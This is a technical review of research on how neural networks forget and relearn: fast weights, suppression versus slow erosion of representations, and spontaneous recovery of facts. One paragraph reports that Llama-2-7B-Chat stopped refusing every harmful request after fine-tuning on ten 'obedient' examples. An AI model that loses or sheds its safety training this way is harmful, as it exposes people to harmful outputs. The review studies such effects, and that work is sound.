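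Harvey and Stone tested this with a network of the same size as Hinton and Plaut's, again trained on 100 random pairs. In one experiment they made it forget by training it on five new pairs, and in the other they moved its weights about as far in a random direction. They then trained the network on five further pairs and tested it on the original hundred.

After one epoch, performance on the original pairs had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63.4%) when the forgetting came from new learning, and in 248 of 380 (65.3%) when it was random. Harvey and Stone acknowledge that training doesn't follow a straight line, and that a new task has many solutions, so training may move the network toward a nearby one. All the runs also started from the same original task and reused the same twenty sets of new pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 380 independent runs would be.

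The improvement might also have nothing to do with memory. Harvey and Stone credit Hinton with suggesting that training on new pairs may make the network's outputs less extreme. A network whose outputs are often extreme and wrong has a large squared error, which more moderate outputs would reduce. Harvey and Stone counted the runs that improved but didn't report how much they improved, so their results can't rule this out.

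Stone and Jupp's theory suggests that practising the old material should work better than learning new material. They proved that the expected improvement on A1 from learning new items is no larger than that from relearning A2. Either kind of training removes the old displacement along the directions it uses. But new items have answers that the original weights didn't produce, so fitting them adds a new displacement.

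### When forgetting is not random

The linear derivation depends on d having no preferred direction. Real networks forget because they learn something else or weight decay shrinks their weights, and neither process moves the weights in a purely random direction.

Weight decay can reverse the effect. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) repeated their analysis but multiplied every weight by the same factor r instead of adding noise. For example, r = 0.8 shrinks the weights by 20%. Relearning A2 then made the network worse at A1 on average.

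Suppose a network's weights have shrunk by 20%, so every output is 80% of what it should be. Relearning A2 restores the part of the weights that lies in the span of A2's inputs. That part also contributes to the output for an A1 item, but its contribution is unrelated to the right answer. In the original network, the other part of the weights added exactly what was needed to produce the right answer. Because that other part is still at 80%, it no longer does so, and the A1 output, which had been a scaled-down version of the right answer, now also contains an unrelated error.

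Stone and Jupp simulated this in a network with 100 weights that relearned 50 of its 100 items. The squared error on each of the other 50 rose by about (1 − r)². The shrinkage had already caused an average error of (1 − r)² per item, so relearning half the items roughly doubled the error on the rest. With 20% shrinkage, the error would rise from about 0.04 to 0.08. The proof assumes that the right answers for A1 are as likely to be negative as positive whatever A2 contains, so it doesn't apply when the two sets have related answers.

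When new learning causes forgetting in a linear network, the displacement of the weights has two parts. The first removes the output that the old weights gave for the new input, and the second produces the right output. If the new items are random, the second part is in a random direction relative to the old items. The first is partly random too, but it also pulls the weights towards zero, because it deletes a piece of the old weight vector.

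For inputs that point in random directions, the pull towards zero accounts for a fraction of that first change (measured by squared length) equal to the number of new items divided by the number of weights. With five new items and 100 weights, this is only 5%. A short spell of unrelated learning should therefore act much like random noise, and relearning some old items should still help the others. As the network learns more new items, the pull towards zero accounts for more of the forgetting, and the argument gets weaker.

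The experiments fit this fairly well. Hinton and Plaut's network forgot because it learned five new pairs, and practicing some old pairs still improved the others almost as much as the practiced ones. In Harvey and Stone's experiments, forgetting from new learning and forgetting from random noise gave similar results after one epoch but soon diverged. Fewer than half of the runs with new learning still showed an improvement after the fifth epoch, while more than half of the runs with random noise did throughout the 50 epochs. So random noise seems to be a reasonable model of early recovery after a little new learning, but a poor model of later recovery.

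Non-random forgetting can also make recovery stronger. In the two-weight example, relearning one item cut the error on the other by 75% when both outputs had moved in the same direction, compared with 25% on average. Continued pretraining may well cause this kind of forgetting. If English-only training makes every French continuation less likely, the errors on French text share a component, and training on a small amount of French could correct much of the error at once. The shared component is probably smaller when a corpus merely lacks virology, so there is less reason to expect practising a few facts about viruses to restore the others.

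The evidence from people is mixed. In a 2001 experiment that Stone and Jupp describe, participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the positions and also improved on the ones they hadn't relearned. Other studies found no such effect, and psychologists have long known that showing people part of a list they learned can make it harder to recall the rest. Stone and Jupp point out that the studies used very different materials and tests, which may explain some of the disagreement.

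### Fast weights

Practising old material in an ordinary network has a cost, because it moves the weights away from the values that suit the newer material. Hinton and Plaut wanted to bring old memories back temporarily and then return to the new ones. They did this by giving each connection two weights. The slow weight, s, holds lasting knowledge. The fast weight, f, changes more quickly and decays towards zero. The network computes its outputs with the sum of the two:

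effective weight = s + f

Because only the sum affects the output, the error has the same gradient, g, with respect to both. The two update rules differ only in their settings:

change in s = −εₛ × g + αₛ × (previous change in s)

change in f = −ε_f × g + α_f × (previous change in f)

Here ε is the learning rate, which is higher for the fast weight, and α sets how much of the previous change carries over into the next. After each update, the fast weight loses 1% of its value. With no further gradient, it halves in about 69 updates, and less than 2% remains after 400.

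This decay gradually transfers knowledge from the fast weights to the slow ones. Early in training the errors are large, and the fast weights provide much of the correction. As they decay, small errors reappear, and correcting these moves the slow weights a little further each time. By the end of training the errors are so small that the gradient can no longer offset the decay, and the fast weights fall almost to zero. Hinton and Plaut trained their network long enough for this to happen with the 100 original pairs and again with the five new ones. When they began to retrain it on old pairs, nearly all its knowledge was in the slow weights.

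The table follows one connection through the experiment, with invented numbers.

| Stage | Slow weight | Fast weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the old pairs | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| After learning the new pairs | 1.70 | 0.00 | 1.70 |
| After brief practice on some old pairs | 1.72 | 0.24 | 1.96 |
| 69 updates after practice stops | 1.72 | 0.12 | 1.84 |
| 400 updates after practice stops | 1.72 | 0.00 | 1.72 |

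Learning the new pairs lowers the slow weight by 0.30. Practice on a few old pairs then pushes the effective weight back up, mostly through the fast weight because its learning rate is higher. The fast weight now nearly cancels the effect of the new learning on this connection. The same thing happens on many other connections, so old pairs that weren't practiced improve too. While this lasts, the network does worse on the new pairs. Once practice stops, the fast weight decays and the effective weight returns almost to where the new learning left it.

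The slow weight also moves slightly during practice, from 1.70 to 1.72, so practice does a little permanent damage. Longer practice would do more, since the slow weights would keep moving towards the old pairs.

Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting a blurred photograph. Suppose you take a sharp picture of a computer screen, and then someone changes the camera's focus. If you photograph the same screen again, you can compare the two pictures to work out a correction, then apply it to any other picture taken at the new focus. Likewise, a few old pairs are enough to estimate how new learning has distorted the network, and the fast weights then apply the correction to all the old pairs.

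The fast weights made the other pairs' recovery temporary, but they didn't cause it. Hinton and Plaut say their analysis works equally well if the network has only slow weights and does all its relearning there. In their own experiment, the fast weights were close to zero when retraining began, so they can't have been storing the old pairs. The trace of those pairs was in the slow weights, which had moved but were still close enough to their old values that a little practice could bring them most of the way back.

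### From fast weights to transformers

Researchers later used fast weights for a different kind of memory. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, added them to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. At each step, the fast weight matrix A changes according to

A(t) = λ × A(t − 1) + η × h(t)h(t)ᵀ

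where h(t) is the network's current internal state, λ is the fraction of the old matrix that survives and η is the learning rate. The last term stores the current state as a pattern of connection strengths. If a later state resembles an earlier one, these connections pull the network towards the earlier one, more strongly if it was recent.

In one test, the network read a string of letters and digits such as c9k8j3f1 and then had to output the digit that had followed a particular letter. With 20 units in its recurrent layer, the network with fast weights got 1.8% of the answers wrong. An LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, got 61% wrong at the same size. With 100 units both made no errors, so fast weights mainly helped a small network remember more.

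The fast weights start from zero for each sequence, so they can't store anything the network learned earlier in training. Ba and colleagues show that, within a sequence, the fast weights have the same effect as attending to recent internal states, weighted by their similarity to the current one. Attention does a similar job in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer can use attention to look up a fact that appears earlier in the text it is reading, but it loses that information when it starts a new text.

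An ordinary transformer has only one value for each weight, with no fast component that could decay and expose an older, slow one. The closest equivalent during training is the optimizer, which keeps running averages of recent gradients that fade quickly. But the optimizer is not part of the model, and Zhou found savings for single facts in a language model even though every relearning run began with a new optimizer. Those savings must therefore come from the ordinary weights.

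Geometry may explain part of these savings. A model that has forgotten some material can relearn it quickly if its weights, in the directions that affect that material, are still closer than a control's to values that work. If those directions overlap for different facts, retraining on some of the facts can help the model recover the others. But a one-layer linear network can't keep information while losing the ability to use it. In a transformer, which has many layers, training may change the final choice of words long before it changes how the lower layers encode a sentence, as in the bilingual model of Luo and colleagues. That model forgot on two timescales although all its weights were of the same kind, so the difference must have come from how training acted on them.

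## Fast suppression and slow erosion during continued training

When a subject disappears from the training data, every batch of the remaining data trains the network towards outputs that leave the subject out. These updates mostly point in the same direction, so the network quickly stops producing outputs about the subject. Random differences between batches also disturb the weights that encode the subject. No examples of the subject remain to correct this damage, but it builds up slowly because random changes largely cancel out.

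### Information that survives a fall in accuracy

Linear probes gave earlier evidence that a network can retain information about a task it no longer performs well. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity while the network stays unchanged. Its accuracy indicates how much information about a task the activity contains.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, trained a network on half the categories in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and then on the other half. The network's accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 63.6%, but the accuracy of a probe of its last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probes of earlier blocks lost about one percentage point at most. The researchers point out that accuracy can collapse without any loss of information,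 for example if training merely shuffles the features that feed into the final layer.

But the surviving information may come from later tasks, since the features a network learns from them can also suit the old task. To test this, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained a network on nineteen image tasks in a row and, for each of the first nine, trained a control network on the same sequence without that task. Just after the first network learned a task, its probe accuracy on that task was 12 to 23 points above the control's. By the end of the sequence the lead was at most 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero, so training on the other tasks alone had produced nearly everything the probes still found.

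*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) acknowledges that a successful probe doesn't prove that knowledge of the task remains, and adds a test that resets the final classifier and measures how much performance is recoverable. This test also needs a control, because a reset classifier can use shared features just as a probe can.

Further evidence comes from relearning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, took small models that could write children's stories with plot twists and fine-tuned them on stories without any. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, 81% of one model's stories had a twist. A control model that had never trained on twists reached 31% in 30 steps and needed 3,000 to reach 81%. The first model had a head start, because 44% of its stories still had a twist before retraining.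 But another model, whose fine-tuning also included a randomisation step, started at 12%, the same as the control, and still reached 56% in 30 steps.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues wanted to find out how long such information lasts and what finally destroys it. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Each sequence starts from a single symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are sixteen symbols. The network receives only these sixteen symbols, as tokens, and not the levels above them, much as a written sentence shows its words but not its grammatical structure.

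Each level has 24 possible symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol had six rules, each replacing it with a different pair. The grammar assigns these pairs at random but never gives the same pair to two symbols, so each sequence has only one structure. Each sequence involves fifteen choices of rule, and there are about 11 trillion possible sequences. Level 1 rules produce the tokens, and level 4 rules expand the root.

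Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with four blocks and 12.6 million weights on the full grammar for a million steps, using 128 new sequences per step. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The remaining rules can generate only one in 32,768 of the original sequences.

This is an unusually pure case of disuse, because the restricted data contains no new rules, every symbol can still occur, and no term in the loss penalises the deleted rules. Continued training ran for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pretraining, using Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay.

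### Testing the output and the representations

For the generation test, the network generated 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, and a program identified which rules had produced them. Before the restriction, about half of the sequences came from rules that Luo and colleagues later deleted. If the network has suppressed those rules, this share is near zero.

The representation test compares the network's internal activity near the end of two sequences. The first is made with kept rules, and the second is identical except that, at one point, a deleted rule for the same symbol replaces the kept one. After pretraining, the activity is almost identical, because the two sequences have the same implications for the next token. When the network no longer recognises the deleted rule, the activity differs about as much as if the second sequence contained a different symbol.

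They also trained a linear probe to identify symbols from the network's activity on sequences that used only kept rules, then tested it on symbols written with deleted rules. This largely avoids the problem that Hess and colleagues found. The grammar assigns pairs to symbols at random, so a network that had never trained on a deleted rule could only guess that rule's symbol from the surrounding tokens.

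Deleted rules soon disappeared from the output, first at level 1 and last at the root. The representations hardly changed until the network had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. They then began to deteriorate at about the same time at all three levels tested.

In the meantime, the network could still use deleted rules to process its input. In one test, deleted rules made up most of the context, but predicting the next token required only kept rules. The network's predictions stayed close to the best possible until the representations began to deteriorate.

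In another test, Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence from the full grammar and had it write the second. After suppression, the network used almost only kept rules, but what it wrote usually fitted the first half, even when the first half contained deleted rules. Much later in training, the two halves often didn't fit together. Nearly all of these mismatches occurred when the first half contained deleted rules, so the network had probably lost the ability to interpret those rules.

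### Why the output changes first

A gradient step on next-token prediction changes the score of each possible token in proportion to a simple difference:

push on a token = its frequency in the training data − the probability the network gives it

Suppose any of six partners can follow a token, and the network gives each a probability of 1/6. If the restricted data keeps three of them, each of the three now follows a third of the time and the others never do. Training therefore applies a push of 1/3 − 1/6 = +1/6 to each kept partner and 0 − 1/6 = −1/6 to each deleted one. Almost every batch pushes the same way until the probabilities match the new data. The network already encodes the first token, so at this level it can make the change by adjusting only how it turns that encoding into a prediction.

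The encoding of a deleted pair is under no such pressure, because the pair never appears in the restricted data and so the loss doesn't depend on how well the network interprets it. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that the average gradient neither damages nor protects these encodings, and that only random variation between batches erodes them.

Suppression takes longer at higher levels because the push is weaker there. A high-level rule affects the next token through many possible chains of lower-level rules, and their effects partly average out. With k kept rules per symbol, there are about k^ℓ chains at level ℓ, and averaging over that many random outcomes leaves a signal proportional to 1 ÷ √(k^ℓ). If a weaker signal takes proportionally longer to act, then

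time to suppress level ℓ ∝ k^(ℓ/2)

With three kept rules, each level should take about 1.7 times as long to suppress as the one below it, and the root about 5.2 times as long as level 1. The measured curves agreed with this, but the theory is well founded only for level 1. Luo and colleagues also trained a simplified version of the network whose features couldn't change. It suppressed level 1 rules as fast as the full network did, but higher-level rules more slowly, so the full network's features must change somewhat even during early suppression. It is still an open problem why the formula fits at the higher levels.

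### Steady pushes and accumulated noise

The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate, η. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. As Wang and Aitchison (2024) explain in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, each update to a weight is therefore roughly η in size, however large or small the gradient. If every update goes in the same direction, then after t steps the weight has moved by about

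steady movement ≈ ηt

If the direction is random at each step, the movements tend to cancel. The expected squared distance still grows by η² at each step, because the cross terms average to zero, and after t steps it is η²t. The typical distance is the square root of that:

random movement ≈ η√t

Moving a weight by a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps under a steady push, but (D/η)² steps under noise. The table gives both step counts for D = 0.01.

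| Learning rate | Steps under a steady push | Steps under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 33 | 1,111 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.000033 | 300 | 90,000 |

Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make suppression take about three times as long and erosion about nine times as long. It also lengthens the time between the two, so the suppressed knowledge stays easy to recover for longer.

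Luo and colleagues tested this at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003, with three random seeds. The three curves for the output of deleted rules coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate. The curves for the representations coincided only when plotted against the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, and the same was true for the linear probe. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values grew roughly as the square root of training time, as expected from accumulated noise.

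Jain and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their story models. Fine-tuning removed hardly any of the information about twists that a probe could find at the lower of two learning rates, and somewhat more at the higher one.

Most real training runs lower the learning rate as they go. Steady movement then depends on the sum of the learning rates, and random movement on the sum of their squares. *Straight to Zero* (2025) recommends lowering the rate linearly to zero. Compared with keeping the rate at its peak, this halves the sum and cuts the sum of squares to a third, so it slows erosion more than suppression.

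#### Why noise damages only what is missing

Many settings of the weights fit the restricted data about equally well. If noise moves the weights in a way that worsens predictions on that data, later gradients push them back, but nothing reverses changes that affect only the deleted rules. The weights can therefore drift among settings that fit the restricted data, most of which probably don't encode the deleted rules.

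Theory for simpler cases supports this picture. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, studied plain stochastic gradient descent, which lacks Adam's rescaling of gradient steps. When the learning rate η is low, the weights settle near a set of equally good solutions in about 1/η steps, then move along that set over about 1/η² steps. Some of this slow movement can be systematic rather than random. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, found that the random choice of training examples alone is enough to make representations drift in such a network.

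The square law may not hold in every network. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, analysed small networks in which noise moved the weights along the set of solutions only indirectly, by first pushing them off it. In several of these networks, the rate of drift depended on the cube of the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate to a third would make a given amount of drift take 27 times as long. The networks kept performing their task because the drift only rotated the representations, and the rest of the network adjusted to match. Material missing from the training data has no examples to drive that adjustment.

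### Testing whether continued suppression causes erosion

Erosion might have a simpler cause. The usual loss keeps lowering the probability of deleted rules even when they have almost vanished from the output, which might eventually damage the representations.

To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The new loss ignored any wrong token whose score was more than 8 nats below the highest score, meaning its probability was less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's. With this bounded loss, the share of deleted rules in the output stopped falling at a small value, but the representations and the accuracy of the linear probe deteriorated on the same schedule as before. So the continued push against the deleted rules didn't cause the erosion. The remaining candidate is the variation between batches, which the learning-rate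 experiment also points to.

### Weight decay and a pull towards the original weights

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. This steadily moves weights towards zero and away from their pretrained values. A weight that receives no gradient from the new data shrinks to e^(−ηλt) of its size after t steps, so decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have a large effect. Wang and Aitchison show that, with this kind of decay, each weight is in effect a moving average of the updates from about the last 1/(ηλ) steps. The contribution of pretraining fades as updates from the new data replace it.

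Luo and colleagues repeated the grammar experiment with several strengths of weight decay. When 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise took to erode the representations, the representations deteriorated after about 1/(ηλ) steps. When it was longer, noise eroded them first, and weight decay only slightly sped up their deterioration. Cutting the learning rate to a third delays the effect of weight decay threefold and the effect of noise ninefold, so weight decay is relatively more important at low learning rates.

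Weight decay may still have little effect in a short run. A continued run of 20 billion tokens, in batches of four million, would take 5,000 steps. With the learning rate η held at 0.0001 and the usual decay coefficient λ of 0.1, decay would shrink an unused weight by about 5% over that run.

The opposite kind of regularisation pulls each weight back towards its pretrained value, by a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance at each step. If the noise is independent from step to step, its outward movement and this pull eventually balance at a typical distance of

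√(η ÷ 2λ)

In the experiments, the weights stopped moving away from their starting values, and they stayed closer to those values when the pull was stronger. A strong enough pull kept the probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run, while the weakest pull only delayed the drop in accuracy.

Neither weight decay nor a pull towards the original weights changed how quickly the network stopped using deleted rules. Suppression needs only a small change to the weights, and the training data continually reinforces it. A developer who wants to restore the missing material later could therefore add the pull with little effect on the outputs in the meantime. This also means that the outputs can't show whether the training setup has preserved knowledge a developer wants gone.

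### When the new data has something to teach

Ordinary continued training usually adds new material as well as removing the old. In Hess and colleagues' image networks, each new task required new features, and most of the information specific to an old task was gone soon after the next tasks began. A steady gradient that builds new features might overwrite old ones much faster than noise does, so representations may not last as long in ordinary continued training as they did in the restricted grammar.

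Luo and colleagues also replaced all the rules at one level with new random ones. The network's predictions soon became about as poor as they would be if it could use only the levels below the change, and it then slowly learned the new structure. The representation test here used the new grammar, so it doesn't show what happened to the old representations.

They looked for the same two timescales in the 0.5-billion-weight and 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open-weight models for writing code. They fine-tuned these models on Python files they had rewritten to follow a single style of indentation or text formatting. The gap between suppression and erosion appeared only in some cases.

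The amount of pretraining may matter too. Networks that learned larger grammars, with eight or ten rules per symbol, kept their representations longer. But they had also trained ten times as long beforehand and had larger weights, so the cause isn't clear.

### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout its training on the restricted grammar. They then reset the optimizer and retrained each copy on the full grammar, half of which consists of deleted rules. They measured relearning time for each level as the number of steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in the network's output at that level. For comparison, they also trained a network with the same design on the full grammar from random weights. The published test covers only one random seed, so the details might differ in another run.

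Networks that had suppressed the deleted rules but hadn't yet lost the representations relearned levels 2 to 4 much faster than the fresh network learned them. The savings were greater at higher levels, probably because a fresh network needs so much data to learn these levels. It has to learn the lower levels first. Level 2 needs about 36 times as much data as level 1, and levels 3 and 4 each need about six times as much as the level below. A network that has only suppressed the rules still has the representations and mainly needs to make the rules probable again.

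Level 1 was an exception. The fresh network learned it in very few steps, while the lapsed network always took longer because it first had to undo its strong bias against the deleted pairs.

The savings shrank as the period of disuse grew. By the latest checkpoint, the representations of the deleted rules had gone, and the network relearned only the root rules faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. It relearned the rules at levels 1 to 3 more slowly, so the savings there had become negative.

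#### Why relearning slows before the representations are lost

Relearning time began to rise while the linear probe could still identify the symbols almost perfectly, because suppression continues after its effect on the output becomes hard to see. When a rule's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the network's output barely changes, but the rule's log-odds fall from −6.9 to −13.8. The target of 45% corresponds to log-odds of −0.2. If each step of retraining raised the log-odds by 0.1, a rule starting at one in a thousand would take 67 steps to reach the target and a rule starting at one in a million would take 136, even if the network represented both equally well.

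Luo and colleagues found that the loss on sequences with deleted rules kept rising over this period, so a longer relearning time is not necessarily a sign of erosion. Retraining the networks from the bounded-loss test could help separate suppression from erosion, because their suppression levelled off early while their representations eroded as usual.

The same deep suppression probably explains part of the slow relearning at the end. The network may also have learned representations of the deleted pairs that it then had to undo, or it may have lost plasticity and become slower at learning anything.

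The fresh network is also an imperfect control. A network trained only on the restricted grammar would already have learned the symbols and the kept rules, which might help it learn the deleted ones. Some of the savings at levels 2 to 4 may therefore come from knowledge of the kept rules rather than memory of the deleted ones. The restricted network would also have learned to give the deleted rules a low probability, making it a fairer comparison for level 1. Luo and colleagues included this kind of control in their bilingual experiment but not in the grammar test.

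## Facts that return without being seen again

In the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues had to put the deleted rules back into the training data before the network used them again. But sometimes forgotten material comes back while a network trains only on other things. One low accuracy score therefore can't establish that the network has lost the information, because the drop may be temporary.

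### Documents in a fixed cycle

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open-weight language model with about a billion weights, on 100 news articles. They took ten gradient steps on each article in turn and went through the list five times in the same order. After each article, they measured the loss on all 100.

The loss on the first article fell while the model trained on it and rose as the model moved on to others. In the second pass, it rose only until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the loss had dropped by more than half of that rise. The other articles followed the same pattern. When the researchers shuffled the order on every pass, the loss kept rising until the article came back.

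They measured the effect with a recovery score:

recovery score = (peak loss − loss just before the article returns) ÷ (peak loss − loss just after the last training on it)

For example, if the loss is 1.0 after training, peaks at 2.0 and has fallen to 1.4 by the time the article returns, the score is 60%.

Larger models recovered more. The score rose sharply between 160 million and 410 million weights and was higher still in the largest models, which had up to 2.8 billion. Models that started from random weights also recovered, but less. Taking more gradient steps per article strengthened the effect and freezing the lower layers weakened it, so the effect seems to depend on how well the model fits each article before moving to the next.

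Training seems to make the model process neighbouring articles more similarly. When Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model on one article, the loss also fell on articles shortly before and after it in the list. Because the list repeats, training on the last few articles therefore improves the model's performance on the first one too. The model couldn't have learned the order from the text, since no context contained two articles.

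A toy model reproduces this effect with a slow part that encodes each article and a fast part that adapts fully to the current one. When the next article arrives, the fast part is still fitted to the previous one, so training pulls the two articles' encodings together. Over many passes, the encodings form a circle in the order of the list. The toy model doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in other networks.

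This kind of recovery depends on the neighbours coming back. A subject filtered out of a shuffled corpus has no fixed neighbours, so the same mechanism probably wouldn't restore it.

### The stability gap

The stability gap is a temporary drop in performance on old material when a network starts to learn something new. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found it by testing networks after every training step instead of only at the end of each task, as was usual. In one experiment, networks learned to read handwritten digits at three successive angles, with up to 1,000 stored examples of earlier tasks to practise on. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees cut the final average accuracy by only 6.6 percentage points, but the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks during training fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

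These networks recovered by relearning the stored examples. When a new task begins, the network already fits those examples, so they produce almost no gradient, while the new task produces a large one. The stored examples begin to counteract the new task's gradient only after the network starts getting them wrong. This drop in performance occurs even when a network trains on all the old and new data together (*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, 2025).

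Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, saw a similar dip when they continued pretraining a language model with three billion weights on medical text. The model's accuracy on medical questions fell over the first five billion tokens, then rose past its original level. Meanwhile, it got steadily better at predicting encyclopedia text about medical terms. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model was gaining medical knowledge all along but had temporarily lost some of its ability to follow instructions. Anyone who tested it only during the dip might have concluded that medical training had removed medical knowledge.

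### Spurious forgetting

In both of those studies, the training data could have taught the network the old material again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by using invented biographies. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and universities, and taught it to answer questions about those people. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

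They took copies of the model at different points, retrained each on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the held-out facts would have scored near zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training still scored 96%. The retraining test was also stricter, because the whole answer had to be right, while only the first token had to be right for the 10% figure.

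Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of task alignment, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests those steps were undoing that training. Freezing the lower layers kept final accuracy on the original people at 44% instead of 11%.

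Something similar happened with safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model, refused every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on ten examples that recast it as completely obedient, it refused none. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. Refusing may be easy to learn, and the experiment had no control model without safety training, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was due to memory.

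They also trained another chat model on eight tasks in a row. Its accuracy on some tasks dropped, occasionally to zero, and then rebounded during later training on different tasks. But real tasks overlap, so the later ones may have taught the model something useful for the earlier ones.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, produced a cleaner case, in which old facts returned even though they could not be learned from the new data. They invented two sets of 2,000 people, A and B. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and each attribute had between 127 and 221 possible values. They randomly split each attribute's values in half, using one half for people in A and the other for people in B, so nobody in A had the same birthplace as anybody in B.

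A small transformer learned all the facts about A and B. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 500 new people, without repeating any of the old ones. The new people had values from both halves in one experiment (set C) and only from B's half in the other (set B′).

Fine-tuning on C slowly reduced recall of both old sets. Fine-tuning on B′ barely affected recall of B at first, but recall of A dropped sharply, recovered and then gradually declined. In a version of the transformer with the usual feedforward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, rose back to 93% and then declined to 75%.

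Recall of A was therefore 75% at three points, once during the fall, once during the recovery and once at the end, and accuracy alone couldn't distinguish them. When recall was lowest, the right answer still ranked first among the values in A's half for 97% of the old facts. The model had started to rank values from the other half higher, but it still retained which value in A's half went with which person.

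### Three ingredients of the recovery

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler network. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and a value, the answer. The network multiplies the key by one matrix of weights to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a score for each possible answer.

#### Shared key structure

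All the keys have a component in common, much as questions about different people's birthplaces share most of their wording:

key = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

Here μ is the same for every fact, e is random and specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. The dot product of any two keys is about α, so a training step on a new fact also moves the hidden states of all the old facts. Averaged over the new facts,

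movement of each old hidden state ≈ −α × (average error of the new facts)

where a fact's error is the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. When the researchers lowered α, the collapse became slower and weaker until only gradual forgetting remained.

#### Concentrated new answers

The average error is large only if the errors on the new facts point in the same direction. At first, the network spreads its guesses for the new facts over both halves of the possible answers. If all the right answers are in one half, training on each new fact pushes the guesses towards that half. This produces the common shift, in which the hidden states of all facts, old and new, move in the same direction.

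Suppose the right answer to an old question has a score of 6, the next-highest answer in the same half has 3, and the best answer in the other half has 2. If the shift adds 5 to every score in the other half, the best answer there rises to 7 and the network outputs it instead. But the right answer still has the highest score in its own half, so the network will output it again if the shift goes away.

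When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together almost as far. But the movement hardly favoured either half, and recall of the old facts declined only gradually.

#### Normalisation

Transformers rescale hidden states to a fixed length in every block, a step called normalisation. A larger common shift therefore shrinks the individual part of the hidden state, which is specific to one fact. If the shift has size s and the individual part has size σ, rescaling multiplies the individual part by a factor proportional to 1 ÷ √(s² + σ²). When the two are the same size, the individual part ends up about 29% smaller than it would be without the shift.

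Early in fine-tuning, this shrinkage lowers the loss on the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers, and shrinking them raises the loss. Training then reduces the shift, which the old facts share, so they come back too. Apart from a positive factor, the rate at which the shift grows is

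σ × γₛ − s × γᵢ

The margin γₛ measures how much the shared direction favours the new facts' right answers over the network's current guesses, and γᵢ measures the same for the facts' individual parts. The shared margin soon falls close to zero, because the shared direction can favour the correct half of the answers but can't pick one within it. The individual margin is negative at first, so the shift grows. Once this margin turns positive, the shift begins to shrink. Without normalisation, the term with γᵢ disappears, so nothing reverses the shift and the old facts never recover.

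Recovery comes later than collapse because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each fact individually. The common part of their errors moves every hidden state with weight α, while the error specific to one fact moves that fact's hidden state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the common part had 64 times the weight.

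The full transformer's results were consistent with this. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point of the collapse from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, which the theory doesn't explain.

#### Why the old facts don't recover fully

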